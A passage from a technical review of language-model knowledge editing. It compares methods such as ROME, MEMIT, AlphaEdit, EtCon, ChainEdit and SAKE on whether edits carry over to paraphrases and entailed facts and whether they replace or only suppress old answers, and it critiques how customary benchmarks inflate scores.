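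*FedAlphaEdit* (2026) lists three successors to AlphaEdit: BetaEdit, which measures how much change leaks through the approximate null space; EvoEdit, which updates the null space as edits accumulate; and LOKI, which is designed for continual editing without a stored memory of earlier edits.

The editing methods have changed more than the models used to test them. Chen and colleagues still used GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021) alongside Qwen2.5-7B. The main comparisons in *ALOE* and the multilingual study by Lee and colleagues used newer models, but none with more than about 8 billion parameters.

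## After an edit, does the model give the new answer however the question is worded?

The formula for an edit shows how much of a weight change reaches a paraphrase, but not what the model will then write. For years, researchers measured that with tests on which editing looked close to perfect. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared those tests with the way people normally score question-answering systems. Across three models, average success on their new set of real questions was 95.6% by the customary test and 38.9% by the realistic one. (The paper's headline figure of 38.5% is the average for one of the models, Llama-2-7b-chat.)

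### QAEdit

The new set, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Its edits use the answers those datasets list as correct, whereas CounterFact uses invented ones. For example, one edit changes the model's answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" to "Horacio Coppola". GPT-4 supplied the paraphrase, "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" The researchers edited only questions that a model had got wrong, between 10,213 and 12,715 per model, and started each edit from the original model.

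The study tested six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b: ROME (in a corrected version), MEMIT, MEND, GRACE, WISE and FT-M. The exception was MEND, which does not run on Llama-3. WISE keeps edited facts in a side memory and routes questions to it, and FT-M fine-tunes the model on the new answer. Scores also fell on the older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new questions explain little of the poor result.

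### Four testing choices that raise the score

The gap comes from four choices in the usual test. One is to give the model only the exact prompt used for the edit. The realistic test puts an ordinary instruction, "Please answer the question", before the question.

Teacher forcing can also inflate scores. The tester feeds in the correct answer so far, whatever the model would have written, and checks only the next token. Suppose the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola", split into the tokens "Hor", "acio", "Cop" and "pola", but the edited model would begin its answer with "Hans". The tester marks the first token wrong but then supplies "Hor", and the model predicts the other three tokens correctly. It scores 75%, even though it would name a different man if it wrote the answer on its own.

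*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much teacher forcing can raise scores. Before any editing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 44.9% on paraphrased zsRE questions with teacher forcing and 16.3% without it.

Testers also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model adds. They score the share of matching tokens, so a wrong answer can earn partial credit. In the realistic test, the model writes until it reaches a natural stopping point, and GPT-4o-mini judges the whole answer right or wrong.

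Yang, Sun and colleagues varied these choices separately, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table shows their results as reliability percentages, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instruction added | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
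| Judge instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| No cut-off | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Removing the cut-off lowers ROME's score by 23 points, and removing teacher forcing lowers it by 8, but the size of each drop depends on the order in which the changes are made. When the instruction is absent, removing the cut-off lowers ROME's score from 95.4% to 47.8% and FT-M's from 100% to 20.2%.

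Part of the last drop arguably comes from harsh scoring. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. The judge was told to count repeated answers as wrong, though a user would still have found the right name. In other cases the extra text undermined a correct answer. One model gave the target answer "April 1st" but then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". The last two rows therefore give a range. ROME's edited model started with the right answer 78.3% of the time and gave an acceptable complete answer 55.6% of the time.

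### Results on paraphrases

Average generality on QAEdit fell from 77.9% in the customary test to 35.1% in the realistic one. The full results for Llama-3-8b, in percent, are:

| Method | Edited prompt, customary | Edited prompt, realistic | Paraphrase, customary | Paraphrase, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 56.0 | 98.8 | 57.6 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 86.5 | 57.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 88.6 | 56.6 |
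| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 36.6 | 10.3 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 87.6 | 13.8 |

(ROME and MEMIT score 12 to 14 points higher here on edited prompts than in the 3,000-question breakdown, which is more than random sampling would produce.)

Rewording the question lowers success much less than realistic testing does. Across all models and methods, success under realistic testing was only about four points lower on paraphrases than on the edited prompts. But as in the ten-question example, the averages can be similar even when the model answers the two wordings of a question differently. ROME gave the new answer for 69.1% of facts on one wording and 57.0% on the other, so it could have given the new answer to both for anywhere from 26% to 57% of facts.

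GRACE scores higher on paraphrases than on the prompts used for editing. Paraphrases seldom trigger its memory, so the unedited model probably answers them and gets some questions right that it got wrong in the original wording. If so, part of every method's paraphrase score may not come from the edit.

The customary test inflates the average score on CounterFact paraphrases, which was 40.5% across all models and methods but fell to 28.3% in the realistic test. Some scores rose in the realistic test, however. ROME's score with Llama-3-8b went from 42.2% to 49.1%, and MEMIT and FT-M also gained slightly.

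### After a thousand edits

A deployed model would need many corrections, so Yang, Sun and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits to one model, one after another. After the last edit, realistic reliability averaged 9.3%. FT-M scored 40.5%, while the other five methods averaged under 3%. On paraphrases, ROME and MEMIT scored below 1% for all three models, and FT-M scored between 27% and 46%.

FT-M damaged unrelated knowledge in the process. With Llama-3-8b, its realistic locality was 0.4%. GRACE kept locality at 100% but hardly changed any answers. Larger batches helped MEMIT, which did best with all 1,000 edits at once, but no method that could edit in batches reached 30% at any batch size. When the researchers made 100 MEMIT edits in five batches, each new batch damaged the facts written by earlier ones.

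AlphaEdit, which was not among the six methods, holds up better. Gu and colleagues made successive edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct using a set of 1,000 zsRE facts. On paraphrases, AlphaEdit scored 92.1% with teacher forcing, but when the model wrote freely, it scored 67.8% by exact match and 77.8% by a judge model. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports a steeper fall for AlphaEdit on zsRE, from 82.0% to 45.1%, with 743 edits made one at a time to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

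The paper's own method, GLIME, fine-tunes five MLP layers on each new answer while repeating a few earlier edits and continuing to train on unrelated examples of good and bad responses. It also removes the part of each update that lies along directions used by earlier edits. In free generation, it scored 59.8% on zsRE paraphrases. On MQuAKE, where the edits were written as incomplete sentences and the paraphrases as questions, it scored 80.0%, compared with 51.4% for AlphaEdit.

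### Facts that stay tied to the text around them

All of these edits start from a single prompt and its answer, but new information more often arrives as running text, such as a news report. One way to add it is to fine-tune the model to predict that text. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B this way, then asked about the facts in the order they appeared. The later a fact came, the worse the models recalled it. ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, dropped by up to 56% between the first facts and the last.

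The proposed explanation is context reliance, meaning that the model learns to produce the fact after the particular sentences that preceded it. If a text gives Messi's date of birth and then says he won the 2022 World Cup, the model may link the victory to both Messi and the birth date. To test this, the researchers put the earlier sentences back in front of the question, after checking that those sentences didn't contain the answer. The probability of the right answer recovered almost completely, so the model had stored the fact but needed the old context to retrieve it.

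The paper also shows how a single training step can produce context reliance in a simplified one-layer transformer. The model attends to a relevant token, such as "Messi", and a context token, and training links the new answer to the mixture of the two. Suppose both tokens receive equal attention and the step has size 0.8. With both present, the new answer scores 0.8 and the old one 0.5. Without the context token, the new answer drops to 0.57 and the old one rises to 0.71, so the old answer wins. With a step larger than 1, the new answer would win in both cases. The proof therefore shows that training can cause context reliance, which is a weaker claim than the paper's description of it as an inherent consequence. The experiment with the restored context is better evidence.

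Zhou and colleagues trained models on several reworded versions of each text, but recall got worse for facts at every position and still declined from early to late facts. They suggest that the rewording added noise, or that repeating the same content reinforced the dependence on context. Splitting the text into separate sentences slightly improved recall of later facts but greatly reduced recall of early ones, perhaps because a sentence that begins with "he" no longer shows who "he" is. More training steps didn't help. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the decline from early to late facts was steeper in larger models.

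COIN, a proposed remedy, adds a penalty whenever the model's prediction from the full text differs from the one it makes from only the last five or ten tokens. This cut the early-to-late drop in ROUGE from 41.8% to 22.9%. The models wrote their answers freely, but ROUGE measures word overlap, so a wrong answer can earn partial credit. When the right answer was "the 1930s", plain fine-tuning produced "the 1990s", which still matches one of the two words.

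### EtCon: practise the answer after the edit

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, from October 2026, still describes generalisation in model editing as "far from satisfactory", partly because one prompt and one answer don't determine what a model should write in very different situations. Two other methods from 2026 give the model more to learn from by having it practise using the new fact.

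*EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) edits the model first and then consolidates the edit. To make the edit, the researchers have the model write out its reasoning about the question, put the new answer at the end, and fine-tune the MLP output matrices of five layers on the resulting text. Once a token's probability has grown by 60%, a cap removes the incentive to raise it further.

Consolidation uses reinforcement learning. The model writes eight complete answers to an edited question, a set of rules scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Correctness counts for 70% of the score. The rest depends on the format, whether there is unnecessary text, and whether the reasoning agrees with the answer.

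Li and colleagues tested EtCon by letting the edited model generate freely until it stopped on its own, with GPT-4.1 judging the answers. After 1,000 successive QAEdit edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, EtCon scored 70.7% on the edited questions and 62.7% on paraphrases. The next-best method, FT-M, scored 34.1% and 33.2%. On zsRE, EtCon's paraphrase score fell from 63.1% after 1,000 edits to 48.7% after 3,000.

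Both stages are necessary. On CounterFact paraphrases, the edit alone scored 1.8%, while the two stages together scored 53.4%. Consolidation alone raised the zsRE paraphrase score only from 2.4% to 4.7%, presumably because training can't reinforce an answer that the model almost never writes. The choice of rewards also matters. Without the reward for avoiding superfluous text, the CounterFact paraphrase score fell to 22.4%, and the model sometimes listed the old and new answers together.

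Models still score lower on paraphrases than on the edited questions, because consolidation trains them only on the questions used for editing. The gap was widest for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which scored 88.6% on edited zsRE questions and 53.5% on paraphrases. The choice of layers to edit also affects the gap. In Llama-3, moving the edit from layers 7–11 to layers 17–21 raised reliability on zsRE from 73.5% to 76.7% but lowered generality from 63.1% to 53.2%.

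The comparison with older methods probably gives EtCon an advantage, because the test asks the model to reason step by step before answering, which EtCon trains it to do and the older methods don't. AlphaEdit scored 14.0% on zsRE paraphrases in this test, compared with the 77.8% that Gu and colleagues reported for the same model and dataset.

### Training through background stories

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, measured how step-by-step reasoning affects an edit. They used Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which are larger than the models in most editing studies. In their method, Gemini 3 first writes a short news story that presents the new fact as true. The model being edited then writes questions that require combining the fact with something it already knew. One copy of this model is given the story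 and answers the questions. A second copy, which usually doesn't see the story, learns to match the first copy's output probabilities, either on the final answers alone or on the reasoning as well.

The table gives Qwen3-32B's accuracy, in percent, on reworded questions about the edited facts. FictBio contains 38 plausible updates, many about invented people, and MQuAKE-CF contains 341 false facts. The models generated their answers freely, either directly or after reasoning.

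| Method | FictBio, direct | FictBio, reasoning | MQuAKE-CF, direct | MQuAKE-CF, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7 | 6.2 | 52.5 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 61.7 | 7.0 | 65.1 | 24.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 13.5 | 72.0 | 28.3 |
| Fine-tuning on reworded questions | 100 | 97.7 | 100 | 98.1 |
| Stories, answers only | 99.4 | 97.1 | 96.6 | 73.5 |
| Stories, with reasoning | – | 97.7 | – | 96.7 |

Locate-then-edit methods do far worse when the model reasons before answering, partly because the old answer reappears in its reasoning. On FictBio, ROME's score fell from 90.3% to 5.3% even when the question kept its original wording. This probably explains much of AlphaEdit's poor result in the EtCon test, and it matters because current models commonly reason before they answer.

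The stories are unnecessary if the only goal is to handle paraphrases, since ordinary fine-tuning on a few dozen rewordings of the question did as well or better. But its locality for direct answers on MQuAKE-CF was only 52.7%, against 83.3% for the story method. The success of reworded questions does not contradict the failure of reworded texts in the work of Zhou and colleagues, because a reworded passage still puts the fact after the same earlier material, whereas a reworded question asks for it with no passage in front, as a user would.

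Both forms of training change far more of the model than ROME does. Gao and colleagues train an adapter (a set of added weights) across all the linear layers, then merge it into the model. The story method took 0.1 to 0.6 GPU-hours per fact on Qwen3-32B, depending on the dataset. Li and colleagues timed AlphaEdit and MEMIT at under eight seconds per edit on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

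## Does an edit carry over to the facts that follow from it?

A model can answer every paraphrase of a question the same way and still contradict itself. Suppose a model labels "A viper is a vertebrate" as false, and an editor corrects it. If the edit generalises to paraphrases, the model also labels "Vipers are vertebrates" as true. But it may still label "A viper has a brain" as false, even though every vertebrate has one. A paraphrase test would miss this contradiction. The model lacks consistency under entailment, which requires a model that labels a statement as true to do the same for whatever follows from it.

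The formulas behind ROME and MEMIT give little reason to expect an edit to carry over to the facts that follow from it. "A viper has a" shares its key with "A viper is a" and so receives the whole change, but the editor tuned the new value to produce one answer, "vertebrate", and nothing in the procedure connects being a vertebrate to having a brain. An edit is even less likely to carry over to facts about other subjects. A new US president usually means a new first lady, but "first lady" has a different key and so probably receives almost none of the change.

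### An early test on small models

The viper example comes from *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021), an early study that judged edits by whether related answers were consistent. The study fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to label statements true or false and BART-base to answer questions, both models with roughly 100 million parameters.

After each edit, they checked whether the model gave the new answer, answered paraphrases the same way, and got entailed facts right. They also checked whether other answers had stayed the same, using random facts and a harder set they called local neutral data, which contains facts about the same subject that are independent of the edit. For example, if the edit concerns an award the chemist Mary Good received, a local neutral fact is where she studied.

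Even before editing, the models were not very consistent. Their answers to paraphrases matched 69.5% of the time on zsRE and 25.8% of the time on questions built from the Wikidata database. On LeapOfThought, a set of linked true-or-false statements, a model that got the premise right also got the entailed fact right 85.6% of the time. The models did much worse in the other direction. For example, a model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models were consistent in this way only 16.5% of the time. A model that rejected one in six premises at random would score about the same. The 85.6% score may therefore mean only that the models knew many of the facts separately.

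### The SLAG objective

To improve on this, the researchers trained a learned editor, which, like MEND, uses an auxiliary network to produce the weight change. Its training objective, SLAG (Sequential, Local, and Generalizing), adds five terms for each edit:

loss = λ₁T(edited input) + λ₂T(paraphrases) + λ₃T(entailed facts) + λ₄D(local neutral facts) + λ₅D(random facts)

T is the ordinary training loss, which is low when the edited model gives the desired answer. D is the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, so it penalises any change. The coefficients λ balance the terms. In sequential training, the editor makes several edits in a row, each starting from the weights left by the previous one, and the training objective sums the losses.

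Single updates made the models much more consistent across paraphrases. On questions that the model had answered wrong, agreement rose from 61.4% to 94.5% on zsRE and from 24.7% to 84.6% on the Wikidata questions. Accuracy on entailed facts rose from 58.3% to 75.5%, but 58.3% is a poor baseline because the model had rejected all of the premises before the update, so consistency did not yet require it to accept the facts they entail.

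The entailment term does not seem to have helped. When the researchers added it to the objective, success on entailed facts fell by 4.6 points, a difference small enough to be chance. Gradient descent (SGD) with no special objective did almost as well as SLAG on these facts. The table compares the two methods after one update and after ten successive updates, in percent.

| Measure | SGD, 1 update | SLAG, 1 update | SGD, 10 updates | SLAG trained on single updates, 10 updates | SLAG trained on runs of ten, 10 updates |
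|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer given (zsRE) | 99.4 | 94.3 | 82.7 | 0.1 | 87.6 |
| Paraphrases agree (Wikidata) | 68.8 | 80.7 | 54.5 | 40.8 | 65.5 |
| Entailed facts right (LeapOfThought) | 72.5 | 75.5 | 61.3 | 49.3 | 50.5 |
| Local neutral answers unchanged (Wikidata) | 41.5 | 47.9 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.4 |

An editor trained only on single updates severely damaged the model within ten updates. Training on runs of ten updates prevented the worst of the damage, but accuracy on entailed facts was still no better than guessing true or false at random. The result in the last row is less serious than it looks because many of the answers that changed were already wrong. Accuracy on the Wikidata questions as a whole fell by only 3.6 points.

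Changes spread to other facts, but they did not follow the logical connections between them. The researchers flipped a model's answer to each of 10,444 claims in turn and recorded which other answers changed. The most damaging 5% of these edits each made at least 211 correct answers wrong, and the researchers could see no reason why particular claims were linked.

### ChainEdit: edit the consequences too

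Later work mostly tests the consequences of an edit with RippleEdits, a benchmark from Cohen and colleagues. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates several of its tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. When asked for the profession of Prince's sibling, the model should then give the new sibling's profession. It should also name the new sibling when asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, since Prince founded the label. Another RippleEdits test, logical generalisation, covers facts that follow from an edit by a rule, such as the rule that the first lady is the president's spouse.

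Standard methods do badly on logical generalisation. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores of 18.8% for MEMIT and 21.0% for AlphaEdit on 100 single edits. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes working out the consequences of an edit in advance and adding them to the model along with the original fact.

They first mine rules from Wikidata. For each relation in the benchmark, they sample 10,000 known pairs and look for other paths that often connect the same two things. For example, people's nationality often matches the country of the city where they were born. This gives 3,120 candidate rules. A language model then rates each rule on a five-point scale, and they keep only those rated "True" or "Usually True". In the main experiments, people also remove some of the remaining rules. The comparisons between rule sets use about 180 rules each.

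For each edit, ChainEdit finds the rules that mention the edited relation and fills in their variables. For example, if the edit changes Alice's father to Carol, one rule implies that Alice's mother is Carol's spouse. ChainEdit queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets "Mary", and edits in the new father and mother together.

With this addition, MEMIT's logical generalisation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 18.6% to 58.7%. But its reliability fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because several edits to one subject conflict when they use the same key. MEMIT-Merge, a variant designed to handle this conflict, reached 61.5% logical generalisation and 98.2% reliability.

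ChainEdit reached 58.7% by writing the consequences into the model, using rules mined for the benchmark's own relations. The gain therefore partly measures how well the rules cover the test, and doesn't mean that the model now works out consequences itself. Another experiment shows how little the model infers on its own. The researchers put the missing intermediate fact into the prompt, so that the model only had to combine it with the edit. With that fact supplied but without ChainEdit, accuracy on questions that chain facts together rose from 33.2% to 68.4%, but logical generalisation reached only 33.1%.

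### K-Edit: take the consequences from a knowledge graph

*K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) finds the facts that follow from an edit by using a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. In the paper's example, an editor changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, but the model still names Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's spouse. (The next section examines whether the old answer survives inside the model.) K-Edit looks up Sunak's spouse in the graph and adds the edit "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is Akshata Murty".

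The added edit treats "the United Kingdom Prime Minister" as its subject, so its key forms at "Minister" rather than "Kingdom". This should also reduce the competition for one key that hurt MEMIT in ChainEdit. K-Edit makes the original edit first because the added edit might otherwise attach Murty to Johnson. Computing both edits at once lowered accuracy from 14.5% to 12.6%.

Those figures come from MQuAKE, whose questions require two to four linked facts. On GPT-J, MEMIT alone scored 8.1% and K-Edit scored 14.5%. Both are far below the unedited model's 43.4% on the same questions, scored against the old facts. When the model reasoned step by step, K-Edit scored 17.0%, slightly less than plain ROME at 18.1%.

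Unlike Dong and colleagues, the K-Edit researchers checked how much of the gain came from directly adding the facts being tested. They removed every added edit that contained a link used in the test questions. Accuracy fell to 11.5%, still well above MEMIT's 8.1%, so about half of the improvement carried over to links that no edit had supplied. The proportion was similar for Falcon-7B.

### SAKE: steer towards the consequences

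Activation steering normally adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs, leaving the weights unchanged. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) uses a more flexible version that treats a fact as a set of prompts. For each edit, a language model such as GPT-4 writes about 100 paraphrases and 10 to 50 implications. *SAKE* runs each prompt through the model being edited twice, once alone and once after an instruction that makes it give the new answer, and saves the last-layer activations at the final token.

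They then compute a linear map, h → Ah + b, that gives the first set of activations the mean and covariance of the second. When a user's prompt is close enough to the stored ones, the system applies the map before the model writes its answer. A looser similarity threshold catches more paraphrases but also more unrelated questions.

On Llama-2-7B, SAKE answered 44.3% of questions about the new object's properties correctly, compared with 27.5% for ROME. On questions that reach the subject through a description, like the one about Paisley Park Records, SAKE scored 27.6% and ROME 8.3%. Scialanga and colleagues did not report results for logical generalisation, and they say the method can't easily handle reversed relations.

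They also gave MEMIT ten of the implications as extra edits, and it scored below ROME on every test of whether the edit spread, probably again because of competition for the same key. Listing the consequences is therefore not enough if the editing method can't store them together.

### Where the methods stood in June 2026

Two papers from June 2026 compare how well editing methods handle the facts that follow from an edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the more informative, because every method in its comparison received the same list of consequences to edit in. These are its results on RippleEdits for Llama-3-8B, in percent. The last column covers other facts about the edited subject, which should stay the same.

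| Method | Logical generalisation | Chained facts | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 58.3 | 38.9 | 43.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 60.5 | 43.2 | 55.7 |
| AlphaEdit with ChainEdit | 62.7 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| SAKE | 62.5 | 49.3 | 58.7 |
| JNO | 72.1 | 58.2 | 72.4 |

MEMIT's 58.3% is almost the same as its score with ChainEdit's rules, although the set-ups differ. Most of the improvement over the usual 20% or so seems to come from having the list, whichever method writes it into the model.

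JNO, the researchers' own method, chooses the new values for the edited fact and its consequences together. One penalty keeps values similar when their keys are similar, since one matrix can't easily return very different values for similar keys. Without this penalty, logical generalisation fell to 61.2%, level with the older methods. A second penalty limits how much a fact can change if its key resembles that of a fact to be preserved. JNO also rejects an edit if the planned values wouldn't produce the intended answers, which happened in 3.7% of cases. Huang and colleagues suggest that future tests leave some of the consequences out of the edit. Until that is done, it's hard to tell how much of the 72.1% comes from inference rather than storage.

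*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) builds its tests automatically. The researchers collect facts about the entities in existing editing questions, use a program called AMIE3 to find rules in those facts, and have a language model write questions from the rules. They report a gap of up to 24 points in F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer, between edited facts and their consequences. The largest gap came from fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, which scored 24.6 on edited facts and 0.5 on consequences.

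These results are weak evidence about current methods. All the models tested were versions of GPT-2, and most of the direct edits failed. ROME's best score on the edited facts was 16.4. Knowledge Neurons, another method, scored 1.3 on edited facts and 14.3 on their supposed consequences. The higher score can hardly come from edits spreading, because so few of the edits worked. Some of the questions also don't test consequences. For example, one question asks for Carl Sagan's occupation, but it was generated from a rule about pages that share a thumbnail image.

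### Could an editor write in every consequence?

Each source for the list of facts that follow from an edit has its own errors. ChainEdit prompts the model being edited to fill in the missing names, so it writes any wrong answer into the weights as a fact. K-Edit relies on its knowledge graph, which can conflict with other edits. If one edit makes Bill Gates the owner of the Lakers, K-Edit adds that the Lakers' owner was born in Seattle, even if another edit has changed Gates's birthplace to New York. Huang and colleagues audited their own lists and found a mistake or a conflict in about one in ten.

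The number of edits also grows quickly with the number of links in a question. If every entity has ten relevant facts, one change needs 10 added edits to cover questions with two links, another 100 for three links and another 1,000 for four. K-Edit stopped at two links. It kept its scores on standard tests with 1,000 facts edited at once, but those tests only require the new answer to be more probable than the old one. AlphaEdit was stable up to about 3,000 successive edits. With ten added edits per change, about 270 changes would reach that number.

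Exceptions are a harder problem, because a rule that usually holds will sometimes produce a false edit. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with the rule that spouses share a citizenship. If an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship to Australian, the model's answer for her husband is supposed to change too, but many real couples have different citizenships. ChainEdit's rule about Alice has the same weakness, since learning that someone has a different father doesn't normally mean they have a different mother.

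Some rules don't determine which fact should change. If A and B turn out to be siblings and siblings share a father, either A's father or B's must be corrected. Dong and colleagues store both options and leave the choice to the user. *The Anatomy of an Edit* lists Prince's mother among the facts that should not change when he is given a new sibling. The same edit can therefore count as a success or as damage, depending on which facts are taken to follow from it.

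Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this difficulty is very general. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it isn't clear whether it should conclude that both are American, both Canadian or both something else. Many consequences of an edit are also only probable. Learning that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it's venomous, but few people could say by how much. The 2021 study, which had the same lead author, used "A viper is venomous" as its example of a fact that the vertebrate edit should leave unchanged.

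The 2024 study trained an 83-million-parameter model on an artificial world in which, for instance, a person's university makes some occupations more likely. A statistical model of the same world calculated what each edit should imply, which gave a definite standard for judging the edited model. After fine-tuning, the model gave the new answer for every edited fact, but it got only 1% of related questions right when the edit should have changed their most likely answer. A larger model might do better. Adding further edits, as ChainEdit does, would not fully solve the problem, because it would record the most likely occupation as certain when the evidence only makes it more probable.

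## Does an edit replace the old answer inside the model or only suppress it?

Edited models sometimes go back to their old answers. Gao and colleagues saw this when a model reasoned before replying. In the K-Edit example, a model edited to name a new prime minister still named the previous one's wife. The old fact may remain in the weights while the edit only strengthens a competing answer. If so, rewording a question could weaken the new answer and bring back the old one, making the model semantically inconsistent.

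In one sense, an edit can't erase anything. For example, anyone who kept a copy of the matrix that ROME adds to the weights could subtract it to restore the original model. It is harder to tell whether the edited model can still produce the old answer without the saved matrix, so researchers intervene on the model after the edit and check whether that answer returns.

### One mask for many edits

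Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a set of weights that all edits depend on. They trained a binary mask, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the edited matrix, and multiplied the two entry by entry. A one keeps a weight and a zero deletes it. Each training fact had its own edited matrix, but all of them shared the mask, so it could succeed only by finding something the edits had in common. The training loss has three terms:

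loss = βD + max(0, s − 0.10) + max(0, 3 − [log P(old) − log P(new)])

D is the KL divergence between the output probabilities of the original model and the masked one, and it discourages other changes in behaviour. The second term penalises the mask if s, the share of weights it deletes, exceeds 10%. The third term is zero once the old object is about 20 times (e³) as probable as the new one.

For ROME, the researchers trained the mask on 3,000 CounterFact edits and tested it on 1,700 others from the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they wrote 1,000 facts in one batch, trained the mask on a single edited layer, and tested it on another 1,000. The table gives their results in percent. The last column is the share of unseen edits on which the masked model's most probable next token matched the original model's.

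| Edit and model | Weights deleted | Old object preferred, training edits | Old object preferred, unseen edits | Same top token, unseen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 83 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 90 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 87 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 82 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8 | 87 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 88 | 70 | 60 |

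Without the mask, the edited models ranked the old object above the new one in under 2% of cases, except for GPT-2 XL after MEMIT (7%). The ROME masks also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama-3.2-3B for ten relations that were absent from training.

The researchers then ran ROME with the mask already in place, and editing success fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights. But more than a third of the edits still worked, and ROME calculates its update as if every weight were available, so deleting any tenth of them might weaken an edit. The paper doesn't report a result for a random mask of the same size.

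### The overattention account

Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer adds to an answer's score using the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an intermediate vector to get scores for words. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer added 4.55 to the new object's score, about 35 times the 0.13 it had added to the old object's score before the edit. The attention layers after it also added far more than usual. In Llama-3.2-3B, the edited layer's contribution grew only modestly, and the jump came in attention layers 19 to 21. Later MLP layers mostly contributed about as much as before. The mask removed the jump in the attention layers' contributions in both models.

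They call this overattention. In their account, the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal for the new answer. Later attention heads pick up so much of that signal that the old fact no longer reaches the output, although the MLP layers still carry the old fact.

These measurements show how much attention layers add to a score, not where the heads attend. A head that attends to the subject exactly as before will add more if the vector it copies has grown. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports a more direct experiment, which copied the unedited model's attention weights into ten consecutive middle and upper layers of the edited model. On two tests with unrelated facts, the probability of the correct answer rose by 29% and 739% in relative terms, and that of the edited answer fell by 54% and 90%. So attention does shift after an edit, but the experiment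 dealt with damage to other facts and doesn't show that edits succeed because of the shift.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* supports part of the account. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, middle and late attention layers supplied most of the added support for the new answer. However, attention and MLP layers both worked against the old one, so the behavior of the MLP layers changed too. In-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, produced a similar pattern. The pattern may therefore reflect how these models promote any new answer, rather than being specific to ROME and MEMIT.

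### Could the mask supply the old answer?

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress knowledge without overwriting it. Their best argument is that the mask works on facts it wasn't trained on. It can't contain the answers to 1,700 unseen questions, so most of those answers must come from the model.

The mask does more than undo the edit, though, because it deletes whole weights. If an edit raises a weight from 0.5 to 0.6, undoing the edit would subtract 0.1, but the mask subtracts the full 0.6. Only 18% of the deleted weights were among those that ROME had changed most, so much of what the mask removes belongs to the original model.

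These extra deletions seem to matter. If the mask only removes the edit, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, should return towards its original level. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, it rose from 17.8 to 44.5 after editing and fell to 25.7 with the mask. But in four of the six cases, the mask raised perplexity further. The researchers also tried a simpler method that picked out the largest weights in the edited matrix. Setting those weights to zero reversed far more edits than restoring their original values did. Restoring the original values removes only the edit, so some of the reversal from zeroing must have come from deleting original weights.

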